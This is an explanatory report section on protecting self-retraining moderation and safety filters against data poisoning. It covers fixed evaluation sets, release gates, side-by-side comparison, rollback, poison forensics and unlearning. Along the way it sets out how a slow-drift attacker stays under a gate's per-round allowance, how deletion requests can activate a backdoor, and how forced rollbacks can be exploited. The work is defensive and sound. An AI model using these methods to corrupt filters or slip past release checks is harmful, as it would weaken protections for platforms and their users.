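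The poisoned share of the training data probably matters less for backdoors than for slow drift, because ordinary users almost never send the trigger and their data do little to contradict the hidden rule. A slow drift attacker who wants a filter to accept all adverts for counterfeit watches has to change its response to inputs that also appear, correctly labelled, in the clean data. More clean data should therefore make the attack harder, as it does for attacks on centroid detectors and on common words in SpamBayes. Where few ordinary users discuss anything similar, the attack may behave more like a backdoor.

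Most of these experiments also trained a model only once, on data whose labels the attacker had chosen. But Souly and colleagues continued training some poisoned models on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoors slowly weakened at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. A filter trained only on new, clean data might therefore gradually lose a backdoor, while retraining on the full archive would repeat the same poisoned examples in every round.

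## Fixed evaluation sets and release gates

Controls on training data can let an attack through, so a team also needs a release gate, which is a test that each retrained filter must pass before it replaces the version in use. To catch slow drift, the gate needs a standard that stays the same while the filter changes. The team therefore measures every version on an anchored evaluation set, which is a fixed, labelled and access-controlled set of test inputs.

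### Building the set

The team should choose the test items before the period it wants to test, because an attacker may have written some of the current traffic. A forum that starts retraining on users' posts in January could use posts from the previous year and add examples written by staff. People should label the items without seeing the filter's scores, because otherwise its mistakes could end up in the test as correct answers.

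Each label needs a record of the policy it follows and that policy's date. Suppose the forum bans adverts for a certain product in June, and the filter starts blocking posts that are labelled harmless in the set. With dated labels, staff can see that the policy changed and that the filter is right.

The evaluation set should cover every type of harm the filter is meant to block, as well as harmless posts that look similar, such as a collector asking how to spot a fake watch. Without harmless items, a filter that blocked everything would pass. Measuring false positives takes many items because the acceptable rate is so low. If a filter wrongly blocks none of 3,000 harmless items, the 95% confidence upper bound on its false positive rate is still about 0.1%.

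*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen set of tests that includes past failures. The team reruns the tests after any change to the model, the prompt templates or the underlying documents, checks for problems such as weakened refusals, and then accepts the change or rolls it back. For a moderation filter, a change to the threshold should also trigger a rerun. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 could let through as much abuse as a poisoned update, so the gate should test each version at the threshold it will use in deployment.

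None of the items in the fixed evaluation set may enter training, because the filter could learn to block those particular posts and still accept others like them. This can happen by accident if a tester sends the items through the live service, where the next retraining round may collect them with other users' posts. The team should run the tests on a separate copy of the filter and search new training data for near-duplicates of test items. It should also limit who can read the set, since an attacker who knew the items could try to change the filter without changing its answers to them.

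### Why the baseline must stay fixed

Retraining always changes a few decisions, so a gate has to allow some loss. Suppose a filter initially catches 99% of the harmful items, and the gate lets each new version catch up to 0.5 percentage points less than its predecessor. An attacker uses the full allowance in every round:

| Round | Harmful items caught | Loss against the previous version | Loss against the first version |
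|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 99.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 98.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 | 98.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 points |
| 3 | 97.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 4 | 97.0% | 0.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 13 | 92.5% | 0.5 points | 6.5 points |
| 26 | 86.0% | 0.5 points | 13.0 points |

All 26 versions pass the gate, even though by the last one the filter has lost 13 points and its false negative rate has risen from 1% to 14%. If the team retrains every two weeks, this takes a year. A gate that allows a total loss of at most one point from the first version would reject the third retrained version, after six weeks.

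A smaller allowance per round wouldn't solve the problem. On a set of 300 harmful items, half a percentage point is one and a half items, which is hard to distinguish from the ordinary effects of retraining. An attacker who takes even smaller steps may change no decisions on the set in most rounds. If each new model is compared with a fixed baseline, these steps add up until they are large enough to measure.

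A filter that has improved since its first version needs a stricter baseline than that version. If the first version caught 90% of scams and a later one caught 98%, an attacker could bring the rate back down to 90% and the filter would still pass a comparison with the first version. The team can prevent this by comparing each new version with the best result so far for each type of harm.

The team should rarely lower the baseline, and should give a written reason when it does. If the team allows a new one-point drop every three months, an attacker can lower the score by four points a year.

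Some recent tools for testing updates still use a moving baseline. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) describes a release gate for text classifiers that creates variants of labelled examples, for instance by adding spaces or typing errors. It stores them with a hash, a digital fingerprint that shows whether anyone has edited the file. The gate then takes the examples that both the old and new versions classify correctly and checks whether the new version does worse on their variants.

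In one test, classifiers had to decide how the meanings of two sentences were related. Retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%, but the share of examples that passed the test with added spaces fell from 69% to 45%, so the gate blocked the release. A team that checked only accuracy would have seen a large improvement. The first version was weak, though, and a mature filter might not change this much in one update.

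Each version that Alteron accepts becomes the baseline for the next, which is the weakness in the 26-round example. A team could avoid it by also comparing every later version with the first version's saved results. Hossain and colleagues tested ordinary model updates on sentiment, sentence pairs and news topics, so their results don't show how well the gate would work on a safety filter under attack.

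*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) deals more directly with how changes accumulate, in AI agents that change their own rules. The system reruns the whole test set with all current rules in place. The check fails if any test case gets worse by a set amount, however much the others improve. In a moderation filter, this would stop an improvement in threat detection from hiding a decline in scam detection.

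### How many items a gate needs

In the 26-round example, the false negative rate reaches 3% in the fourth round. Suppose the team wants to notice a rise from 1% to 3% by testing harmful items and counting the misses. With 300 items, it would expect three misses at the old rate and nine at the new one. The exact binomial distribution gives the chance of each possible alarm:

| Alarm goes off at | Chance if the rate is still 1% | Chance if the rate is 3% |
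|---|---|---|
| 6 or more misses | 8.3% | 88.8% |
| 7 or more misses | 3.3% | 79.7% |
| 8 or more misses | 1.1% | 68.0% |

Seven misses is therefore the lowest alarm threshold that keeps the chance of a false alarm below the usual 5%, and it detects the rise about 80% of the time. With 100 items, the threshold would be four misses and would detect the rise only about 35% of the time.

These figures apply to one type of harm. Suppose a set contains 3,000 harmful items, 30 of which are adverts for counterfeit watches. If the filter stops catching half of those adverts, its overall detection rate falls by only 0.5 points. Even if it stops catching all 30, the rate falls by one point, which the fixed-baseline gate in the example would allow. Each type of harm therefore needs its own count and limit.

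Checking many types separately also creates more chances for a false alarm. With ten types, 300 items each and an alarm at seven misses, the chance of at least one false alarm is 28% when every miss rate is still 1%. With 500 items each and an alarm at 12 misses, that chance falls to about 5%, and the gate still detects a rise to 3% in any one type 82% of the time. Labelling 5,000 harmful items is a lot of work, but the team can use them for years.

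So far the old rate of 1% has been treated as known. If a team instead estimated that rate by testing the old version on one sample and the new version on another, it would need roughly 600 harmful items in each sample. Running both versions on the same items requires fewer, about 335 if the new version misses everything the old one missed plus another 2% of the items.

Testing both versions on the same items makes a decline easier to detect because the comparison can use only the items on which they disagree. Suppose the old version misses 10 of 1,000 harmful items and the new one misses 20. If these results came from separate samples, two equally good versions would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about 5% of the time. If both versions took the same test and the new one missed the same ten items plus ten others, all ten changed decisions would be for the worse, which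 would have a probability of 1/2¹⁰, or 0.1%, if the versions were equally good. If the new version instead caught eight of the items the old one missed, but missed 18 that the old one caught, the probability of a result at least that lopsided in that direction would be 3.8%.

A paired comparison also gives staff a list of the new misses. Ten unrelated posts might reflect ordinary randomness in training, but ten watch adverts would be a good reason to inspect the update's training data.

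### Unannounced changes to Perspective

Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores how toxic a comment is, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*). Its history shows how much a filter can change without its users noticing. Jigsaw retrained the model without letting users stay on an old version, and announced only some of the updates.

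Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on about 99,000 short texts that Perspective had scored by September 2020. When they resubmitted the texts in February 2023, the number rated toxic had fallen 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676 (the paper's text gives 49%). About 10,000 texts had gone from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had gone the other way.

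The changes also affected HELM, a public benchmark that compares language models. HELM had been adding models for about six months and kept each model's toxicity scores from when it was tested. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the answers of all 37 models, 24 changed position in the main toxicity ranking. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd.

Nothing suggests that an attacker caused these changes, and many of them were probably improvements. "Are you developing an IoT product" scored 0.78 in 2020 and 0.02 in 2023, while several texts with obscene words went from low scores to high ones. But the collection's only toxicity labels were Perspective's own earlier scores. Resubmitting the texts could therefore show that the service had changed, while measuring whether it had become more accurate would have required independent labels.

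Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that maintainers of benchmarks like HELM keep a control set and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, the maintainers should rescore the earlier models too. A company that relies on someone else's moderation service can likewise rescore an anchored set, for example once a day. Such checks are still needed because, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, OpenAI's moderation service also offers a "latest" version whose underlying model may change.

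Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that Perspective will stay available until 31 December 2026. After that, nobody outside the company will be able to check old results by rerunning the texts. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets as a fixed reference.

### What a fixed set misses

A fixed set can reveal changes only in the kinds of input it contains. If the forum's set has no adverts for counterfeit watches, the watch seller can succeed while the filter still catches 99% of the harmful items in the set. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI systems, describes the same limit. Requiring an updated system to keep its earlier skills protects only the skills that someone tests, so losses elsewhere may go unnoticed. Variants like those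 in Alteron slightly widen the coverage around each item, but they can't add a type of scam that the set lacks.

A fixed evaluation set also becomes outdated. An unchanged filter gives the same answers to the same inputs, so its score on the set stays constant however much abuse changes. The fixed jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues tested got worse at catching new jailbreaks within months, but its score on a set collected at the start would not have changed. They also found that most datasets for testing jailbreak detectors lack the dates needed to measure this kind of decline.

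A third problem arises when developers use the set to improve the filter. If a version fails, they may adjust the training data or settings until one passes. After many attempts, the version that passes may just happen to do well on these particular items.

A test set can give a misleading score even if the classifier was never trained on it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with random data. The researchers created 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could really be more than 50% accurate. They kept the features that were related to the label in the same way in both sets, and built a classifier from the 500 that looked most useful in training. It scored over 63% on the test set because they had used the test examples to choose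 features.

One remedy that Dwork and colleagues propose resembles a release gate. Each question about the test set gets only a yes or no answer, and testing stops once a fixed number of checks have failed. Developers then learn little about the test items, because few sequences of answers are possible. For example, 52 rounds with at most three failures can produce 23,479 different sequences.

To see what this means for a gate, suppose the set has 3,000 harmful items drawn at random. For a filter chosen without any knowledge of them, the probability that its measured detection rate is wrong by more than five points is at most

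2 · exp(−2 · 0.05² · 3,000) = 2 · exp(−15), or about 0.00006%.

Developers who have seen the 52 answers can increase this limit by a factor of at most 23,479, to about 1.4%. If the gate could fail any number of times, there would be 2⁵² possible sequences, about 4.5 quadrillion, and the calculation would guarantee nothing. A real anchored set isn't a perfect random sample, so the figures are only a guide, but they support keeping the answers short and replacing the set after a certain number of failures.

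### Keeping the set useful

Developers need to read the items a filter missed to find out what went wrong, but a release gate soon loses its value as an independent test if they can see its items. A team can avoid this by keeping two sets, an open one that developers study in detail and a hidden one held by a separate group. That group uses the hidden set to test only versions that are ready for release, and reports only whether they passed. If the filter keeps improving on the open set but starts to fail on the hidden set, the developers have probably tuned it to the open items. Any hidden items that developers examine should move to the open set, and the separate group should replace them.

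To keep up with new kinds of abuse, the team can add a dated group of items every few months and keep the old groups. Deleting old items would be risky because an attacker could wait until the team stopped testing for an old scam. If the policy changes, the team can add new, dated labels to the affected items and keep the earlier labels on record. The gate uses the labels that match the current policy.

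Items newly added to the evaluation set have no results from before the attack. If the forum adds its first watch adverts in June, after the seller has spent five months attacking the filter, the June version is a bad baseline for them. The first version may also be a bad baseline if these adverts use a format that didn't exist when the team trained it. For new groups, the gate also needs an absolute minimum, such as catching 97% of the items. The labels for these items need to come from people who haven't seen any version's decisions.

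Testers should also write new harmful examples for every round, which is known as red teaming. They can try subjects and wordings that the fixed set doesn't cover, and an attacker can't prepare for items that don't exist yet. If the filter accepts 10% of a new kind of scam, 29 fresh examples are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. Fresh items are less useful for measuring a trend, because this month's may be harder than last month's. Running older versions of the filter on the same items would help show whether the items got harder or the filter got worse.

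### Running old and new versions side by side

A team can also run an old version of the filter on live traffic without letting it block anything, and compare its decisions with those of the current version. This covers everything users send, including subjects missing from the test set. The most important cases are posts that the old version would have blocked and the new one accepts. If a forum receives 100,000 posts a week and 300 of them fall into this group, staff can read them all in two and a half hours at 30 seconds each. Finding the same posts with a random audit would take far more work.

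In the watch example, this would have exposed the seller early. From the second week on, the seller's posts scored 0.45 on the filter in use, but the previous version would have scored them at 0.54 and blocked them. If each retraining had lowered the scores by only 0.03, the previous version would have scored the posts at 0.48 and also accepted them, but the original version would have scored them at 0.51 in the third week and blocked them. As with the release gate, the team needs to compare the current filter with a version from before the attack as well as with the previous version.

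An old version of the filter becomes less useful for comparison over time, because more of its disagreements with the current filter are its own mistakes. For example, it may block harmless posts about a product that came out after it was trained. Reviewers can group the disagreements by subject and account and read a few from each group, without being told which version made which decision. For jailbreaks, a monitor that assesses what a prompt does, like the one Piet and colleagues built, could help sort the disagreements. Posts that both versions accept don't appear in the comparison, so random audits are still necessary.

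### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has rules on systems that keep learning, but they probably don't cover most moderation filters. Article 15 applies to "high-risk" systems and requires them to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). If such a system continues to learn after release, its developers must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. Self-labelling seems to be this kind of feedback loop. The article also requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate, but it doesn't prescribe fixed evaluation sets or release gates. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in its provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

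A system can count as high-risk because of its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) name eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement, and describe the list of uses within them as exhaustive. Content moderation is not one of the areas, so an ordinary moderation filter or jailbreak detector would normally fall outside Article 15. A filter could still be covered as part of a larger system, such as one that screens job applications, because the draft guidelines treat components that jointly influence a decision as a single system. They also note that AI systems built into very large online platforms are subject to separate risk management duties under the Digital Services Act.

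The other high-risk category is AI used in regulated products, for instance as a safety component. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the rules for the listed uses will not apply until 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028.

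## Rolling back a corrupted filter and finding the cause

When a poisoned version gets past the release gate, the team has to choose which earlier version to restore and work out how the poisoned data got in. Both tasks depend on records made before anyone knew about the attack.

### What a team needs to keep

Each saved version of the filter needs the model's weights, its own thresholds, the code used in that round, and the exact versions of any other models involved, such as one that produces embeddings or assigns labels. The thresholds matter because an old model may block far too much or too little at a threshold that staff introduced later.

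The team should record when each training example arrived, which account or source it came from, what label it got, and who or what assigned that label. Staff can then pull out everything one account has contributed since a certain date, or every label assigned by a particular version of the filter. Without these records, they can restore an old filter but can't safely retrain it.

Keeping every version takes little storage. A filter the size of Sangfor's, with 1.7 billion parameters at two bytes each, takes up 3.4 gigabytes, so a year of weekly versions needs about 177 gigabytes. A team that keeps only the ten most recent versions may delete the last clean one before it discovers the attack.

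With a more detailed log, a team can repeat past training exactly. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) recorded the examples in each small batch, their order, the random seed, the learning rate and the step number. For a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, this log was 0.037% the size of one saved copy of the model. Abdullah X then replayed the training without a random 5% of the examples. Every value in the result matched that of a separate run in which those examples had no effect.

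The replay has to start from a copy saved before the first bad example and use the same hardware and software as the original training. One replay took 52 minutes, compared with 53 for the original training, because the removed examples were scattered throughout. If m bad examples are spread at random through the training, a team can expect to repeat about m/(m + 1) of it, which is half for one example and 95% for 20. After a slow drift attack, the team can at least skip the rounds before the attack began.

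### A twelve-week attack

Suppose a forum retrains its filter at the end of every week and numbers each version after that week. The watch seller starts sending poison in week 5, so version 5 is the first to learn from it. In week 17, with version 16 in use, a moderator notices that adverts for counterfeit watches are getting through.

The usual response to a faulty release is to return to the previous version. But version 15 has learned from eleven weeks of poison and is nearly as bad as version 16. If each round lowered the adverts' score by 0.04, the saved versions would give these scores:

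| Version | 4 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of a watch advert (blocked at 0.50 or above) | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

The last clean version is version 4. Staff who look for the last version that still blocks the advert will choose version 14, which was trained on ten weeks of poisoned data. One more round of retraining with the seller's posts would then undo the repair.

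Returning to version 4 throws away twelve weeks of legitimate learning. Suppose 1,000 harmful posts now arrive each week: 100 watch adverts, 600 other posts of kinds that were already common in week 4, and 300 of kinds that have appeared since. Version 16 misses all the watch adverts and 5% of everything else. Version 4 misses 5% of the older kinds, including the watch adverts, but half of the new ones. The last two rows of the table show two other options, with assumed figures for the retrained filter:

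| Filter | Watch adverts accepted | Other older kinds accepted | New kinds accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 16 | 100 | 30 | 15 | 145 |
| Version 4 | 5 | 30 | 150 | 185 |
| Version 4, retrained on filtered data | 10 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Versions 4 and 16, blocking what either blocks | 5 | up to 30 | up to 15 | up to 50 |

On these figures, a plain rollback stops the attack but lets through more abuse overall.

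To recover some of the lost learning, the team can start from version 4 and repeat the later rounds without the suspect data. If the forum adds 10,000 posts a week to its training set and 500 come from the seller, weeks 5 to 16 contain 120,000 posts, of which 6,000 are poison. Removing those 6,000 isn't enough if the filter labelled its own data, because a poisoned version assigned the labels from week 6 on. Some innocent users' posts and some other sellers' adverts may therefore be mislabelled.

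The team can first retrain version 4 on the posts that people labelled by hand, which are the safest data. It can then work through the remaining posts in order, using each repaired version to label the following week's data. People still have to label examples of the new kinds of abuse, because version 4 would accept half of them and a successor trained on its labels would do the same. At the speed of Sangfor's automated process, twelve rounds would take 8 to 12 days, though reusing saved data should shorten this.

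### Finding the round in which behaviour changed

With 16 versions, staff can run the watch adverts through all of them. For a longer history they can use binary search, which tests the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Eight tests are enough for 256 versions. Binary search works only if the behaviour changed once and stayed changed. In a slow drift attack, the decision changes long after the poisoning begins, so staff should compare scores as well as decisions.

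Even with the scores, a team may not be able to identify the first poisoned round. If ordinary retraining moves the scores by 0.03 in either direction, a drop of 0.04 in version 5 would hardly stand out. The team can also look up the earliest post from the accounts it suspects, and roll back to a version that predates both that post and the first visible change.

The code or the labelling model may have changed in the same week as the retraining round that produced the drop, so identifying the round isn't enough to identify the cause. Staff can repeat the round with one change each time, such as using the previous week's code or leaving out the suspect accounts. If the drop disappears only when they leave out those accounts, the accounts' posts are the likely cause.

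### Tracing a failure to its training data

If the team has no suspects, it can use a method from *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) that starts with one misclassified input and searches the training data for the examples responsible. Testing examples one at a time rarely works, because poisoning usually depends on many examples acting together. On a simple attack, an older technique that estimates each example's influence separately had precision (the share of flagged examples that were really poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples it found) below 69%.

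Shan and colleagues search by groups instead. They estimate how each training example affects the model's weights and use these estimates to divide the data into two clusters. They then adjust a copy of the model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never seen one of the clusters, D₁. If x is the misclassified input and y the wrong answer, the method treats D₁ as innocent when

loss of y on x, original model ≥ loss of y on x, model without D₁.

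A low loss means the model gives that answer a high probability. If the loss on the wrong answer is no higher without the cluster, the cluster wasn't needed to produce that answer. The method then sets the cluster aside, divides the remaining data and repeats the test until it can't remove anything more.

In the watch example, the investigation would start from an advert that the filter accepted. If the filter were made to forget posts about football, it would still accept the advert. Forgetting the seller's posts would weaken that decision, so those posts would remain until the end.

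The researchers tested the method against six kinds of attack on image classifiers and a malware detector. Precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8%. The search took about an hour for the malware detector, which had 600,000 training examples. At those minimum rates, a search for the forum's 6,000 poisoned posts would find 5,808, miss 192 and wrongly flag about 94. The missed posts might not matter much, because in one attack the poison that the method missed had contributed far less to the result than a random selection of the same size.

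Attackers who tried to hide their poisoned data mostly weakened their attacks. In one test, they added 10,000 extra images to blur the line between poisoned and clean data. This lowered the precision of identifying poisoned data from 99.8% to 94.1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 21%.

The method can also help distinguish poisoning from other failures. An input that evades the filter, or one that the filter gets wrong by chance, doesn't depend on one group of training examples, so forgetting either cluster tends to change the result. In the researchers' tests, the method never misidentified either kind of failure as poisoning. They warn of "false flag" attacks, in which someone designs a failure so that the method traces it to an innocent party. They recommend keeping reliable records of where data came from and having a person confirm the result before anyone acts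 on it.

These experiments traced poison within a single training set. When a filter is repeatedly retrained on its own labels, the posts that cause a failure may include innocent users' posts that a poisoned version mislabelled, so a correct search could still point to the wrong people. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, look for the responsible participants instead of individual examples. Their method is for systems where many participants train a shared model on their own data, and it works after a poisoned model is in use.

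### Retraining without the poison

Retraining from scratch discards the corrupted weights, but if the forum trains the new model on everything it has stored, the model will learn from the same 6,000 poisoned posts and wrong labels. The team has to remove the poisoned data first, and it may not find all of it.

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the manipulated data a developer has to find to repair a model. They manipulated 1% of an image classifier's training data, then retrained the classifier without the manipulated images that the developer was assumed to have identified. Identifying 80% of them was not enough to remove the damage. In a set of 50,000 images, that would leave 100 of the 500 manipulated ones.

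Removing more of the poison can work. In *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026), a detection method found about 90% of the poison in a set of 45,000 images, leaving roughly 40 poisoned images. After retraining, the hidden trigger worked only 1.3% of the time. Both studies tested the same simple trigger attack, but on different networks, so moderation teams can't rely on a general figure between 80% and 90%. When staff are unsure, discarding everything from a suspect source is safer than picking out individual posts, although it removes more clean data.

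### Unlearning as a shortcut

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen training data from a finished model without retraining it. This would be useful for a large filter, because the team could keep twelve weeks of learning and remove only the seller's influence.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods. They gave each method every poisoned example, which is more than a real team could expect to have, and up to 10% of the computing time of the original training. None removed the effects of every kind of poisoning, and retraining without the poisoned examples did better overall.

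The results depended heavily on the attack. One attack aimed to reduce an image classifier's general accuracy, and its 750 poisoned images lowered it to 81.7%. Continuing to train on the clean data brought accuracy back to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% from full retraining. But the same method typically failed against attacks that made the model misclassify particular inputs, even though general accuracy stayed high. A slow drift attack on a safety filter is more like these targeted attacks.

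Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. Poisoned examples move a model farther than ordinary ones do, so undoing their effect takes more steps. They also move it almost at right angles to the direction in which clean data moves it, so further training on clean data does little to reverse the change. A forum's ordinary posts about football and exams would likewise do little to change how the filter classifies watch adverts.

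Later results are mixed. *MUBox* (2025) found that success in removing the poison's effects varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack, even when the owner had identified the poison. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) developed a method for teams that no longer have their training data but can obtain a small set of examples with the same kind of corruption. It nearly eliminated hidden triggers with little harm to the model. With wrong labels, which are more relevant to a self-labelling filter, it recovered much, but not all, of the lost accuracy.

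Unlearning sometimes works even when only part of the poison has been found. Goel and colleagues report that Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the parts of a network most associated with the bad data, removed a trigger when only 10% of the poison was known. The method failed completely when labels had been swapped between two classes, and removing the trigger noticeably reduced overall accuracy. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, improved the method and cut the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%.

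A repaired filter can also pass every test and still be easy to corrupt again. *Forgetting by Rewriting* reports that unlearning reduced a trigger's success rate to 3.3%, but brief further training that included a few known poisoned images raised it to 97.0%. The same training raised the rate to only 28.5% in a clean model, and to between 23% and 36% in models retrained without the poison. The unlearning result comes from a single run, but it is worrying for a filter that keeps learning, because an attacker who is still posting supplies similar poisoned examples.

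Unlearning may be a useful temporary repair while the team prepares a clean replay. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which repairs models that summarise texts, checks performance on clean data every ten steps and returns to the previous saved copy if the score falls below 95% of the original. This check protects the quality of the summaries, but a team would need a separate test to find out whether the poison was gone.

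### Choosing what to do first

On the day of the discovery, the team has no replayed filter yet and needs something quicker. It should first freeze updates, since every further round adds more poison. Freezing doesn't repair the filter, so the forum would go on accepting all 100 watch adverts a week. But a short freeze probably does little other harm, since the unchanged jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues tested got worse over months, not days.

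Running version 4 alongside version 16 looks best on the example's figures. The forum blocks a post if either version would block it, so the seller gains nothing from corrupting the newer one, and the forum keeps the benefit of version 16's training on new abuse. But this produces more false positives. If each version wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless posts, the two together could block up to 0.2%, or more if version 4 is badly out of date. Running two models also costs more and may add a delay.

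If the team knows exactly what is getting through, a hand-written rule or human review can cover the gap. A rule that blocks posts naming a watch brand and a price takes minutes to write, but it would also block collectors' posts, and the seller could soon learn to avoid it. Human review is more accurate. If 2,000 posts a week mention watches, reading them all takes about 17 hours at 30 seconds each. Neither method helps with other changes the attacker may have made that nobody has noticed.

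Full rollback makes the most sense when the team doesn't know what the attacker changed, or when the corrupted version is doing serious harm. Before switching, the team should test the old version on recent kinds of abuse to see which ones it misses, and cover those with rules or reviewers. The team also has to close the route the attacker used. If the forum returns to version 4 and resumes retraining as before, the seller can repeat the twelve-week attack.

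Temporary measures need an end date. After an outage at the internet company Cloudflare, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) listed questions for affected organisations, including whether they planned to undo their emergency changes or had let them become permanent. A temporary rule against watch posts would likewise become permanent if everyone forgot about it.

Replacing the filter also doesn't undo its past decisions. The forum has to rescreen the posts it accepted in weeks 16 and 17, preferably with both versions, and may need to go back further for other kinds of abuse.

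### How attackers could exploit the repair

An attacker who can make the forum return to version 4 benefits because the filter loses everything it has learned since. On the figures above, the number of new kinds of scam that get through would rise from 15 to 150 a week. Some systems roll back automatically, like the centroid detector that resets when false positives pass a limit. An attacker could cause false positives, perhaps with a dictionary attack like the one on SpamBayes, wait for the reset, and then send scams that the old version doesn't recognise.

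A moderation filter is therefore safer if an alarm stops updates and alerts a person, who decides whether to roll back. An attacker can still do harm by making every update fail the gate, which keeps the filter from learning anything new, but that damage builds up slowly enough for staff to respond.

Removing data can also be risky. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes an attack with two sets of correctly labelled images. One set trains an image classifier to respond to a hidden trigger, and the other suppresses that response, so the model behaves normally in tests. The attacker then asks the operator to delete the second set, and the trigger starts to work. A service that honours deletion requests should run its release gate after each removal, as it would after adding data. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poisoned data that makes unlearning take so much time and computation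 that the repair itself overloads the operator.

### Documented rollbacks

Companies do roll back filters that go wrong. The documented cases mostly concern spam filters, and the published explanations point to ordinary errors.

Microsoft's email service provides several examples. In 2021, a change by Microsoft sent incoming messages to junk folders, according to CyberTalk (2021). Microsoft reverted the change and then reprocessed the misfiled messages. About 12 hours earlier, users had been unable to forward emails, a separate problem that Microsoft blamed on a recently deployed spam rule. BleepingComputer's *Microsoft disables bad spam rule flagging all sent emails as junk* describes another case, in which Microsoft disabled a rule change that had marked outgoing mail as spam. A change to the model for outgoing mail caused a similar problem in December 2024, according to AppRiver's *Users'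 outbound Exchange Online email messages may be incorrectly flagged as spam* (2024).

Two machine learning errors followed in April 2025. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* reports that a model flagged legitimate Adobe emails for two days, apparently because they resembled spam. BornCity's *Exchange Online* reports that a model wrongly marked messages from Gmail accounts as spam from 25 April until Microsoft fixed the problem at the beginning of May. Expert Insights' *Microsoft Investigates Exchange Online Issue Causing False Phishing Alerts* describes a later incident in which engineers switched to human review and restored legitimate messages from quarantine.

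The most detailed account comes from Cloudflare (2025), whose bot detector scores how likely each web request is to come from an automated program. The model reads its list of features from a file that Cloudflare refreshes every few minutes to keep up with attackers. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries. The file then exceeded a fixed limit of 200 features, which crashed the software that routes customers' traffic.

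The failures began affecting customers at 11:28. Staff first suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing as good and bad files alternated every five minutes, and the company's separately hosted status page happened to go down too. By 13:37, they were confident that the file was responsible and were working on a rollback. They stopped the creation of new files at 14:24, then distributed an earlier good one, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

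Restoring the older file helped more than going back to older software. An earlier version of the routing software didn't fail requests, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots saw many false positives. A team should therefore test its fallback with the same faulty input before relying on it.

In a later post, Cloudflare said that its products would use the last known good configuration where possible, which it calls "fail stale". This suits a sudden fault, where the version from an hour earlier is good, but after a slow drift attack, the last configuration that seemed to work may already be poisoned.

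There appears to be no published case of a company rolling back a spam, malware or moderation model because of gradual poisoning. That is only weak evidence that no company has done so. Almost all the email incidents above involved false positives, which senders and recipients notice within hours. A filter that has learned to accept one seller's adverts produces far fewer complaints, and a company that repairs it has little reason to tell anyone.
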